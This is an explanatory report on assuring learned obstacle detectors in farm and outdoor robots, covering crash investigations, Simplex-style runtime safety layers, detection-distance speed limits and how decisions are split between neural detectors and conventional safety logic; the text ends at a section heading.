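# Assurance of learned obstacle detection in outdoor robots: runtime monitors, safety envelopes and human fallback

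## Why is a learned obstacle detector hard to trust outdoors?

Obstacle detection is the part of a mobile robot that works out whether something is in the way. On a driverless tractor, weeding rover or farm drone, it has to pick out people, animals, wires and fallen branches against soil and moving leaves, early enough for the machine to stop. Many developers now use a *learned detector*, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example data. It is usually a neural network that reads camera, lidar or radar input. The older alternative is *conventional safety logic*, hand-written sensing and control that an engineer can analyse line by line, such as a laser scanner that cuts drive power when anything enters a fixed zone.

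Conventional logic is easier to trust than a learned detector, but the sensors it relies on can miss obstacles in a crop. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé et al., 2026) describes the Grillon, a weeding rover from the French firm Cyclair that works a strip 3 metres wide at 1.2 metres per second. Its safety lidar sits 80 cm above the ground because the crop would set it off if it were any lower. The beam therefore misses anything shorter than 80 cm, including a person lying down. A camera can be pointed down into the crop, but its images have to be interpreted, and learned detectors are by far the best tool for that.

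A learned obstacle detector makes two kinds of mistake. It can fail to report an obstacle that is there, which is a *missed detection*, or false negative, or it can report a danger that doesn't exist, which is a *false alarm*, or false positive. A missed detection can kill someone. False alarms are a nuisance, and they also tend to cause missed detections.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A camera records light and colour in fine detail but does not measure distance directly. Lidar times the reflection of laser light to measure the distance to each point the light hits, and these points together give a rough shape. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its outlines are coarser, but it works better in dust and can measure how fast an object is moving.

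The detector then marks objects and usually labels each one. A tracker links the marks from one moment to the next to work out each object's heading and speed. A planner predicts where the objects will go and picks a path around them, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking.

The best public record of one obstacle going through this whole chain comes from a self-driving car crash. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the software's moment-by-moment record. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software labelled her a vehicle. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software labelled her "other", meaning unknown. Over the next four seconds the label alternated between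 vehicle and other, then changed to bicycle, back to other, and to bicycle again.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it had no past positions from which to predict a path. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It placed the woman fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. Even then, the car held back emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had programmed because they worried that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres.

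The sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software kept misclassifying her, which was just as bad as missing her because the later stages depended on the label. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and lists the company's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

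### Training and the confidence threshold

To train a detector, people first draw a box around every obstacle, such as a person, cow or tractor, in a large set of images. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the network's boxes match the ones people drew. Developers hold back some of the images to test the detector. The finished detector gives each box it outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an engineer chooses the score above which the robot treats a box as real.

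That choice is the *confidence threshold*. Lowering it helps the detector find more people but also causes more false alarms. *Recall* is the share of real people that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real people. *The Case for AI-Enabled Gate Monitoring as Farm Security in the UK* (2026), a review of farm cameras, cites a wildlife-camera model that reached 99% precision and 95% recall on humans at a threshold of 0.90. Even with this good performance, the model missed one human in twenty.

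How do developers pick the number? Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, who build robots for solar construction sites, did it in the standard way for an experimental detector. They took the threshold that maximised a score called F1 on 50 validation images:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the people found, FP the false alarms and FN the people missed. At the best threshold, 0.45, recall was 87.5%, so the detector missed 16 of the 128 people in those images. The formula weights FP and FN equally, which is reasonable for comparing detectors but strange for deciding how a heavy machine should behave around workers.

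The false alarms are a constraint, though. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, tested person detectors on orchard video at settings that produced between one false alarm per second and one every two minutes. They considered this range reasonable for a system with suitable filtering. Without filtering, even the setting with the fewest false alarms would stop a tractor thirty times an hour.

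Filtering usually means waiting for several frames to agree, which works because false alarms tend to come and go between frames. A detector that misses a person in one frame may still detect them in a later one, since the robot captures many frames as it approaches. But these frames aren't independent, because whatever makes a person hard to find in one, such as tall grass over most of the body, is generally still there in the next.

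### What an average score hides

Suppose 6% of the 1,000 images of people in a test set show someone lying down, falling or on a ladder. The counts below are invented, but the 6% is close to the share in the orange-grove images that Pezzementi and colleagues collected.

| People in the test images | Present | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, crouching or walking | 940 | 912 | 28 | 97% |
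| Lying, falling or on a ladder | 60 | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 936 | 64 | 94% |

The 94% figure does not show how the misses are distributed. More than half of them fall on the small group, which includes the people least able to get out of the way.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Pezzementi and colleagues scored each detector by the share of people it found, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings and requirements for how accurately it placed the box. A detector that led a major urban benchmark at the time scored 48.8 on typical poses and 14.0 on unusual ones, but its score on the main test set was 44.2, close to its score on typical poses. The researchers' own detector scored 62.7 on typical poses and 41.1 on unusual ones, but only 16.8 on people who were less than 30% visible. The researchers note that humans often can't find those people in a single frame either.

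Those detectors date from 2017, so their absolute scores are not a guide to current performance, but Agarwal and colleagues found the gap between poses again in 2026. They rendered 200 construction scenes with the same figures in the same places, first standing and then in poses taken from real footage, many of them bent or kneeling. Recall was about 17 percentage points lower for the posed figures. A crouching person fills fewer pixels, so they also ran a smaller comparison in which standing and posed figures had the same height in the image, and a gap of 18 to 25 points remained. These results call for caution because the scenes were simulated, the researchers had adapted a general-purpose detector to construction sites with only 200 images, and swapping one set of digital human models for another also changed recall by 17 points. A second, very different detector also did worse on the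 posed figures, but its result in the smaller comparison was inconclusive.

Part of the problem arises before training, when images are selected. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up about 2% of the examples in the researchers' image library. The researchers probably caused some of this scarcity themselves, because their automatic quality filter removed people whose joints it couldn't locate with confidence. In four different checks, workers in low poses passed the filter at about a quarter to two thirds of the rate of everyone else.

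A more basic problem is that most farm images contain no people. In *A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection* (2022), people appear in 158 of the 805 annotated images gathered by a Robotti field robot. A detector needs some empty scenes in training to learn not to raise false alarms over bushes, but these scenes may also lead it to miss people. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard pedestrian detector with a high rate of missed detections, and suggests that the network may have learned from its training images that orchards generally don't contain people. This explanation is a guess, but a plausible one.

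### Why ordinary verification does not carry over

Safety engineers call a function such as stopping for a person a *safety function*, because its failure would directly raise the risk of harm. A *safe state* is a condition that the robot can reach and hold without hurting anyone, typically standing still with the tool off. *Towards Safe Robotic Agricultural Applications* (2023) designs safety functions for a robotic grass mower and tests them in simulation. It includes two rules about safe states. The mower must stop if the detector gives no output for too long. Once someone has entered the danger zone, the mower may not go straight back to normal work merely because the detector has stopped reporting that person.

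Two scales grade how reliably a safety function must work. Machinery standards use *performance levels*, from a to e, and general functional-safety standards use *safety integrity levels*, from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, safety integrity level 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024), a report from a seminar of safety and machine-learning experts, discusses obstacle detection at about that level. But a detector's recall is the share of people it finds in images. To convert a recall of 95% into failures per hour, an engineer would need to know how often people appear, how many chances the robot gets to detect them and how strongly the misses cluster. The seminar's experts regarded how to infer system safety from component scores as an open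 problem.

With conventional software, an engineer can often reason from the design to a guarantee. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, give a simplified example for a laser-based detection algorithm. Let y be an obstacle's height and x its distance, and suppose analysis shows that the algorithm always detects the obstacle when

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar. If a safety rule demands detection of everything taller than 10 cm, the formula gives the distance within which detection is certain, and that distance together with the brakes gives a maximum safe speed.

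Nobody can write such a formula for a neural network that recognises people. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to networks learning correlations between images and labels rather than a causal rule that an engineer could check. Mathematical proofs about networks exist, but they cover small sets of inputs, and most of the methods do not scale to networks as large as the ones robots use. More broadly, Troubitsyna and colleagues point out that engineers know what to test in hardware and ordinary software, and where faults come from, because hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones. No comparable theory exists yet for learned models. Some of the seminar's experts expect that confidence will have to come from experiment, at least for the foreseeable future.

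It is also unclear what to verify the detector against. A requirement might read "stop for any person", but the network works on pixels, and no one has a complete definition of "person" in pixels. "Obstacle" is even harder to define. Biardeau and colleagues define it as any object or condition that may block the rover or compromise its safe operation, which is reasonable but open-ended. *Unsettled Topics in Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Agricultural Vehicles* (2021) lists holes and soft spots among the problems, so an obstacle need not be a solid object. Some solid objects are also fine to hit. Orchard tractors routinely push through branches and tall weeds, and Pezzementi and colleagues point out that lidar alone can't tell some of those plants from people.

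Finally, outdoor robots encounter situations their training data didn't cover. A robot's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its engineers say it should work (place, weather, light, crop, speed). An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data on which the detector trained. A robot can be well inside its design domain, on a dry afternoon in the right field, and still meet a worker half hidden behind a roll of crop fleece, which no training image contained. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) explains why standard testing gives little warning of this. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test images, so the test only measures performance on similar images. On unfamiliar input, networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, so changing the threshold won't reliably help. This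 is the main reason for adding runtime monitors, separate components that watch for signs that the detector is failing.

A learned detector can lose accuracy even in scenes similar to those it was trained on. When Pezzementi and colleagues trained their detector only on apple-orchard images, it scored 61.1 among apple trees and 41.9 among orange trees. Training on both crops improved its performance on both, but adding a large set of city images made the overall result slightly worse. Both orchards had trees in rows, whereas a farm robot may face larger changes, such as from bare soil in April to head-high maize in August. *FieldSAFE* (2017) is a carefully built public dataset that includes mannequins and live people standing, sitting and lying near a working tractor, but it covers only about two hours of mowing in one Danish field on one October day.

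Poor light and dirt degrade the images a detector relies on. On a Tanzanian dataset cited in *The Case for AI-Enabled Gate Monitoring as Farm Security in the UK*, machine learning detected 69.4% of humans by day but 17.6% at dusk. Human analysts detected only 16.2% at dusk, so the problem was more with the images than the network. The review adds that modern cameras and models handle low light well. Mud on the lens is harder to fix with better equipment. MIRMI's *ICRA 2025* (2025), from the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, describes how dirt, raindrops or fog on an autonomous tractor's camera impair its object detection.

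### What fatal road collisions show

Bansal and colleagues surveyed fatal crashes under automated control for which investigators had published reports, and summarised how the automation responded in four of them. In two, it did not detect a truck or trailer across the vehicle's path. In another, it did not detect a crash attenuator, the cushion in front of a concrete barrier. In the fourth, the software disregarded a pedestrian in Tempe because its label for her kept changing. The researchers conclude that the recurring fault is a failure to register that an obstacle exists. We can't tell from four crashes how often such faults happen, and the researchers warn that these responses did not necessarily cause the crashes.

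In investigators' reports, "undetected" can also mean that the sensors detected an obstacle inconsistently or did not agree on it. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway in front of a Tesla travelling at 69 mph on Autopilot. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the camera system did not consistently detect the truck, and its output never matched the radar's. Emergency braking needed both to agree. Such a rule reduces false alarms but misses more real obstacles. If two sensors each detect 95% of trucks and their misses are independent, both detect the same truck only about 90% of the time. Tesla also told investigators that the braking system was not designed for crossing traffic. The road, which had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, was outside Autopilot's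 design domain too, but the software did not prevent the driver from switching it on there.

The NTSB found that the car in Mountain View, California, sped up from about 63 to 71 mph in the last five seconds before it hit the crash attenuator, with no warning and no automatic braking. Its collision-avoidance systems were designed and tested to recognise vehicles, not crash attenuators. In both crashes, the failure came at least partly from what the designers had set out to detect, so a more accurate detector built to the same specification might have done no better.

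Farm robots mostly move far more slowly than these cars, which gives them more time to react. But they also work among people who kneel, and often have no driver on board to take over. Test protocols are starting to reflect these differences. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) compares a Japanese protocol for tractors with a French one. The Japanese protocol uses one standard obstacle representing a seated human body. The French protocol adds a heated child dummy, which is tested standing and lying in two directions. However, its fog and rain tests use only the standard obstacle, so a robot can pass every test without having to detect a child lying down in fog.

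## Which decisions belong to the learned detector and which to conventional safety logic?

A robot can use a detector that nobody fully trusts if something simpler can stop the machine when the detector is wrong. Driverless farm machines usually have several such protections. AgXeed, a Dutch maker of driverless tractors called AgBots, lists a fairly full set. Before the tractor may work in a field, a trained person surveys the field and its fixed objects, and the survey becomes a *geofence*, a boundary that the tractor may not cross. Inside it, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors detect objects at a distance. When the lidar detects something ahead, the tractor slows down and then stops. If the object moves within several seconds, the tractor continues by itself. If the object is fixed and not on the map, the tractor parks and notifies the farmer, who can decide remotely whether it should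 continue. Touching the front bumper or pressing an emergency button stalls the engine and applies the parking brake.

A geofence keeps the tractor off the road but doesn't protect a person already in the field. An emergency button works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach it. A bumper works only after contact, so the tractor must be moving slowly enough to stop before the bumper is fully compressed. The tractor therefore relies on lidar and radar to detect obstacles far enough away to avoid a collision, and vegetation interferes with both.

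Restarting is risky too. A person who walks away and a person who collapses into the crop both disappear from a lidar beam that passes above the plants. A tractor that restarts by itself needs another way to tell the two cases apart.

### Where certified sensors fail in crops

Jamie Bell's thesis, *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, reviews earlier safety systems for orchard and field machines and finds similar gaps. One autonomous tractor had a horizontal lidar at the front that triggered a relay in the safety circuit, with a bumper as backup. The tractor was blind below the beam, at the sides and at the rear, so it needed supervision and a field closed to the public. Another team angled the lidar downwards, but grass length then affected how well it detected small objects. That system worked for people standing upright, but Bell doubts it would work as well for someone who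 had fallen or was tying a shoelace.

Certification doesn't settle which decisions belong to the learned detector and which to conventional safety logic. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) notes that IEC 61496, the established standard for safety sensors, is mostly meant for indoor and industrial uses. A certificate under it is therefore weak evidence of how a sensor performs in standing wheat. The same paper describes a newer specification, IEC TS 62998, as more useful for farms because it covers outdoor scenes.

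The Grillon weeding rover, which weighs about two tonnes, illustrates this compromise. Its lidar is mounted at 80 cm, which in effect treats everything lower as crop. Obstacles can also lie below that height. Those in the test footage that Biardeau and colleagues collected from rapeseed and maize fields included tarpaulins, plastic debris, pieces of wood, irrigation hoses and, occasionally, people. The researchers propose to cover the gap with a camera and a network that flags anything unlike a normal field.

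Making obstacles easier to detect is sometimes simpler than improving the sensor. Bell's orchard team required everyone near the robot to wear a high-visibility vest. His lidar reserves brightness values above 100 for retroreflective material, so a short hand-written program could find the vests by checking for those values. In his tests, the program found every vest within 4 metres and raised no false alarms, which none of his neural networks managed. But it fails when leaves cover the reflective strips, and it can't detect a trespasser, child or calf without a vest.

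### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture*, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, is the standard design for pairing a capable but untrusted component with a simple, trusted one. An untrusted high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time. A trusted backup controller can do much less, perhaps only brake. A trusted monitor checks the machine's state and switches control to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. Engineers call this general approach *runtime assurance*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating capability from authority. However capable the learned part is, it controls the motors only while the monitor's conditions hold.

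Having a simple monitor check the learned detector is attractive because most of the proof then concerns the simple parts. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, down to E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers can typically build the monitor to level A and the complex function it watches to a less demanding level, such as C. This arrangement assumes that losing the function is tolerable, since the monitor can reject a bad output but can't replace it. A weeding rover that can stand still meets that assumption rather well.

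Fenn and colleagues also warn that simple checks, such as whether a value is within its normal range, may not reveal whether a learned function's output is safe, but that every check engineers add to the monitor makes it harder to verify. An alternative design has a backup but no separate monitor, and relies on the main function to detect its own failure. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned perception can do that.

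Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the idea on a small wheeled rover that could reach about 3 metres per second. A neural network steered it along a corridor. Trusted software, isolated from the network on the same computer, reduced each lidar scan to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. As an obstacle came closer, the software capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped the rover. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the stop triggered within one lidar cycle, a tenth of a second. They kept the camera out of the trusted part because lighting affects images and cameras measure distance less accurately than lidar.

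They also had to keep the side zones narrow, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. A robot working between crop rows has the same problem, and the plants also grow and lean into its path.

The main difficulty with using Simplex for obstacle detection is that the backup doesn't help if the switch relies on the same faulty perception as the rest of the system. Suppose the monitor checks the robot's planned path against the learned detector's list of obstacles. If the detector misses a kneeling worker and the list is empty, the monitor approves the path and the robot doesn't brake, even if its brakes work perfectly. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that a monitor can catch a violation only if its inputs reveal the relevant facts. The corridor rover partly shares this problem, because its network steered by the same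 three lidar distances that the monitor used, so both would have missed anything the lidar missed.

### Perception Simplex: detecting that something is there

In *Perception Simplex*, the source of the simplified detection formula in the previous section, Bansal and colleagues give the safety layer its own obstacle detector. To keep that detector simple enough to analyse, they first work out the minimum information a vehicle needs to avoid a collision.

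It doesn't need to know what the obstacle is. Let x_t be the vehicle's position at time t, and let O₁ to O_M be the patches of ground that M obstacles occupy. Avoiding a collision means that x_t is never in O₁, never in O₂, and so on. That is the same as saying that x_t is never in the union

O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

The union is all the occupied ground, with no labels and no boundaries between objects. The robot can use it to avoid occupied ground without distinguishing a calf from a bucket. The learned layer still assigns labels because they help predict how objects will move. Changing labels disrupted the software in Tempe, but they can't disrupt a safety layer that doesn't use them.

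Other requirements can also be relaxed. If the safety layer underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the vehicle stops early, so only overestimates need a strict limit. In their tests, the researchers allowed an overestimate of 10 cm plus 5% of the distance. An obstacle completely hidden behind another doesn't need to be detected, because a vehicle that avoids the nearer one also avoids the one behind it.

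For the detector they chose an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. In each direction the lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams, and each beam returns one point. Starting from the lowest, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next:

α = arctan(|Δz| / |Δx|)

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. On flat ground the slope is close to zero. Where it changes by more than a threshold, 10 degrees in these tests, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

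The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an upright surface if two neighbouring beams hit it. The line between those two points is vertical, so its slope is 90 degrees. Just below it, the line from the last ground point to the first point on the surface has a slope α between 0 and 90 degrees. Going up through the beams, the slope therefore jumps by α and then by 90 − α. At least one of those jumps must be 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold. If only one beam hits the surface, detection depends on whether α exceeds that threshold.

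The beams spread out with distance, so a faraway obstacle has to be taller for enough of them to hit it. Plotting the minimum detectable height against distance gives a jagged line, and the researchers draw a straight line above it. Obstacles on or above the straight line meet the condition from the previous section, y ≥ ax + b, where y is the obstacle's height and x is its distance.

The guarantee holds only if beams come back from whatever they hit, which fails in dust, smoke, fog and rain. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to land on it, about 17 cm at 75 metres with the lidar used in their road data. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, because the algorithm treats the lowest point as ground. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles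 from ground, not the steps in the full algorithm that filter out noise.

While the vehicle drives, the safety layer compares its own obstacles with the learned layer's. If the learned layer has missed one, and the vehicle could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the safety layer brakes. Once the learned layer registers the obstacle, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the learned planner then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer on the road. Hitting the deer may avoid a worse crash with other vehicles, and the safety layer can't assess that trade-off. The argument is much weaker on a farm, where a slow robot can nearly always stop. Releasing the brakes once an obstacle is registered also limits which crashes the design can prevent. In Tempe the software had registered an object but predicted its path wrongly, so a safety layer that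 checked only for existence might have left the software in control.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. They examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss, because in 153 cases the human-drawn box was too large or out of place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. The result is impressive, but the researchers were judging their own detector, and the scenes contained roads rather than crops.

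### From detection distance to maximum speed

If the safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle at some distance, the vehicle must be able to stop within it. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, L the longest reaction time and a the braking deceleration. A vehicle at speed v travels vL before the brakes act and v²/2a while braking. Setting the total equal to D and solving for v gives the maximum safe speed:

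v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose lidar had a range of 100 metres. For an obstacle 75 cm high, about the rear of a saloon car, the formula gave a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or roughly 40 mph. That limit implies guaranteed detection at only about 21 metres, a fifth of the lidar's range. They then deleted the obstacle from the learned layer's output, at many starting speeds and distances. Below the limit, the outcomes were identical to those of a car that braked from the first instant, but above it more runs ended in collisions.

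The same calculation can be done for a field robot, with invented numbers. Suppose analysis of its lidar guarantees detection of an object of height y at distance x when y ≥ 0.03x + 0.10, with both in metres. The robot brakes at 2 m/s², takes up to half a second to react and must stop a metre short of the object. To protect someone lying on bare soil, it has to detect anything 25 cm high. Detection at that height is guaranteed up to (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.03 = 5 metres away, which leaves 4 metres for stopping. The maximum speed is therefore √(1 + 16) − 1, or about 3.1 metres per second.

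| Lowest obstacle the robot must detect | Guaranteed detection distance | Distance left for stopping | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 30 m | 29 m | 9.8 m/s |
| 40 cm | 10 m | 9 m | 5.1 m/s |
| 25 cm | 5 m | 4 m | 3.1 m/s |
| 16 cm | 2 m | 1 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 13 cm | 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

Going from a 25 cm obstacle to a 16 cm one cuts the permitted speed by more than half, and at 13 cm the robot may not move at all. If dust reduces the lidar's effective range to 3 metres, the limit for a 25 cm obstacle falls from 3.1 to 2 metres per second. The formula makes these trade-offs explicit before anyone drives the robot.

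### Synergistic Simplex: letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex stops more often than it needs to because its safety layer doesn't know where the lanes are. For example, it may brake for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. A learned lane detector could supply lane information, but safety standards bar unverified learned outputs from the safety layer because using them would carry their errors into it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) determines when the safety layer can use such outputs without compromising safety.

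The software can be drawn as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. The safety layer is meant to catch faults in the learned obstacle detector. Whether it may also use the output of another learned function depends on that function's position in the graph.

A function is *upstream* if its output feeds the obstacle detector. On a farm, this could be a learned filter that removes dust from the lidar data. If the filter erases a person along with the dust, the learned detector will miss that person. If the safety layer also uses the filtered data, it will miss the person too and provide no protection. The researchers therefore prohibit upstream functions.

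A function is *independent* of the obstacle detector if neither one's output feeds the other, directly or through other functions. Lane detection meets this definition. When only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still has correct information and catches the miss, so the original guarantee holds. When both fail, the safety layer may wrongly place the obstacle in another lane. The researchers accept this because a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, and the older design didn't guarantee safety in that case either.

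The change still has a price. Suppose both learned functions have failed. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault makes the planner fail, f₂ the chance that the obstacle fault does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The chances of a planner failure are then:

- learned layer alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, these come to 90%, 50% and 70%. Using the lane information loses half of the safety layer's gain in this double failure.

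The definition of independence doesn't rule out both functions failing together, because it concerns how they are connected and allows them to share an upstream component. Lane and obstacle detection read the same camera and lidar, and in a single end-to-end network like the one in the paper, they may well share early layers too. Low sun or a dirty lens could then make both fail at once. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the sensors work and, for the test scenarios, that the lane detection is correct.

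The safety layer also sends information to the learned planner. When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the verified constraints, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the safety layer accepts it. Otherwise, it brakes the robot. Sending information in this direction is much less controversial, because safety doesn't depend on the planner being correct.

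The researchers tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, by making the learned layer miss a parked obstacle. Each system drove each scenario ten times in clear daylight with no other traffic.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a nearby lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
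| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

For obstacles in a neighbouring lane, Synergistic Simplex usually releases the throttle instead of braking, which explains the improvement from one finished route to seven. But none of the systems hit anything in the nearby-lane test, and the experiment assumed correct lane detection, so it measured the benefit of relying on lane detection but not the harm when that detection is wrong. A separate test of the constraint link used nuPlan, a simulator for planners. The car got past the missed obstacle in 29 of 39 runs, because its planner sometimes began a lane change before the car reached the braking zone. No experiment tested the two links together.

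### Crop, dust and moving people

Both designs come from road driving, and their assumptions suit roads better than fields. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. In the worked example above, the robot takes about two seconds to stop from 3.1 metres per second. Someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 3 metres in that time, more than the one-metre margin. Both designs also assume working sensors, but tilling raises dust and wet fields coat lenses in mud.

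Crop is a more basic problem. Geometry is good evidence of an obstacle on a road, where nearly anything that sticks up from the surface should be avoided, but a field robot has to drive through plants that stick up. If the plants are uneven, the slope between neighbouring lidar points exceeds 10 degrees throughout the field, and a faithful implementation of Perception Simplex would brake for the crop.

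If the leaves form a closed and fairly even surface, the algorithm may take that surface for the ground, which causes the opposite failure. An obstacle's useful height is then only the part that rises above the plants. For a canopy of height c, the condition becomes roughly

y − c ≥ ax + b

With the hypothetical lidar above and plants 60 cm high, only the top 40 cm of a person kneeling with their head at one metre is visible, and the guaranteed detection distance drops from 30 metres to 10. A person lying down is completely hidden, so no speed is safe. This calculation shows the same limitation as the Grillon's 80 cm gap. Better lidar or a better proof won't fix it, because the beams never reach the person.

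Geometry is much stronger evidence on farm tracks and bare headlands, in mown orchard alleys, and over fields in early spring. An engineer could reasonably let conventional logic make most of the decisions there, and fewer as the plants grow. The robot's operational design domain would then need a limit on crop height, which is easy to measure.

On a farm, crop rows could replace the lanes in Synergistic Simplex, and a learned row detector could help the safety layer ignore a post in the next row. The argument for trusting the detector carries over only partly. A car needs correct lanes to be safe at all, but a robot that steers by satellite may not need row detection, and a robot that drifts off its row usually just damages some plants. Developers may therefore tolerate errors in a row detector that would be unacceptable in a safety layer. The planned path and the tool's width would often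 be better inputs, since neither has to come from a neural network.

### Three ways to divide authority

Every architecture needs a rule for what happens when the learned detector and the conventional logic disagree. The learned detector may be allowed only to add stops, it may be allowed to cancel stops triggered by the conventional logic, or it may be the only detector.

To compare these, suppose a robot's lidar logic detects 90% of people, its learned detector detects 95%, and their misses are independent. Each hour, the lidar logic also stops the robot for 20 clumps of tall weeds. The learned detector mistakes one of those clumps for an obstacle and raises two false alarms elsewhere.

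| Role of the learned detector | The robot stops when | People missed per 1,000 | False stops per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May only add stops | either part reports an obstacle | 5 | 22 |
| May cancel stops | the lidar reports an obstacle and the learned detector agrees | 145 | 1 |
| Sole detector | the learned detector reports an obstacle | 50 | 3 |

The system misses the most people when the learned detector can cancel the lidar's stops. It then misses almost three times as many as the learned detector alone, because a person is missed if either part fails to detect them. The agreement rule in Tesla's braking system had the same weakness. The differences would be smaller if both parts tended to miss the same people, for example in tall crop, but letting the detector cancel stops would still never miss fewer people than letting it add them. If the detector can freely do both, it decides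 every case and the lidar has no effect.

Letting the learned detector only add stops is the easiest arrangement to defend, because the robot still stops whenever it would have stopped without the detector, however bad the detector is. The drawback is false stops. Twenty-two an hour would drive most farmers to switch something off, so there is pressure to let the detector cancel stops as well.

Engineers can limit the damage by restricting what a cancellation may do. In Synergistic Simplex, lane information can reduce the response from braking to releasing the throttle when the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, but the vehicle still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane. A farm robot might use its camera to dismiss a distant clump of weeds and approach it more slowly, but only a person could clear a stop within a zone close to the robot. AgXeed already gives the farmer that decision for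 fixed objects that aren't on the map, and Nesti and colleagues' rover waited for a human after every full stop. This leaves the decision to a person who may be working from the same murky image as the network.

Fenn and colleagues call a design single-channel when one component, here the learned detector, inherits the whole safety requirement. They think this might be acceptable where the requirements are minimal but is unlikely to be acceptable above that, because engineers have no agreed way to determine how often a learned component fails dangerously. A light, slow robot with a soft bumper might qualify, but Bell's large orchard robot would not. His risk assessment required performance level d during supervised trials and level e, the highest, in commercial use, where untrained people might approach the machine out of curiosity.

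Bell proposed an add-only design instead. One channel counts lidar points inside a fixed volume around the robot and requests an emergency stop if there are too many, a task simple enough for a microcontroller. Other channels look for vests or use neural networks on camera and lidar data. All of them report to one safety controller rated at level e. That rating covers how the controller handles the signals it receives, so it doesn't make the neural networks more reliable. Bell also recommended considering smaller machines, which need less protection.

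All three roles can occur on one robot, depending on where the obstacle is. On the Grillon, a camera that can only add stops would be a second line of defence for a person standing in the row. For a person lying below the lidar's beam, the same camera would be the only thing that could detect them before contact. An engineer who credits the camera as an extra layer for the standing person still has to assess it as the sole detector for the person lying down.

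## How can a monitor notice that the detector is failing?

When developers test a detector, they know which people it has missed because someone has labelled every person in the test images. There are no such labels in the field, so an empty list of obstacles looks the same whether the crop row is clear or the detector has missed a worker kneeling in it. A runtime monitor therefore has to infer failures from indirect signs. These can come from the robot's surroundings, the image, the values inside the network, the detector's output or a second sensor, but some failures produce none of these signs.

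### Unusual, wrong and dangerous

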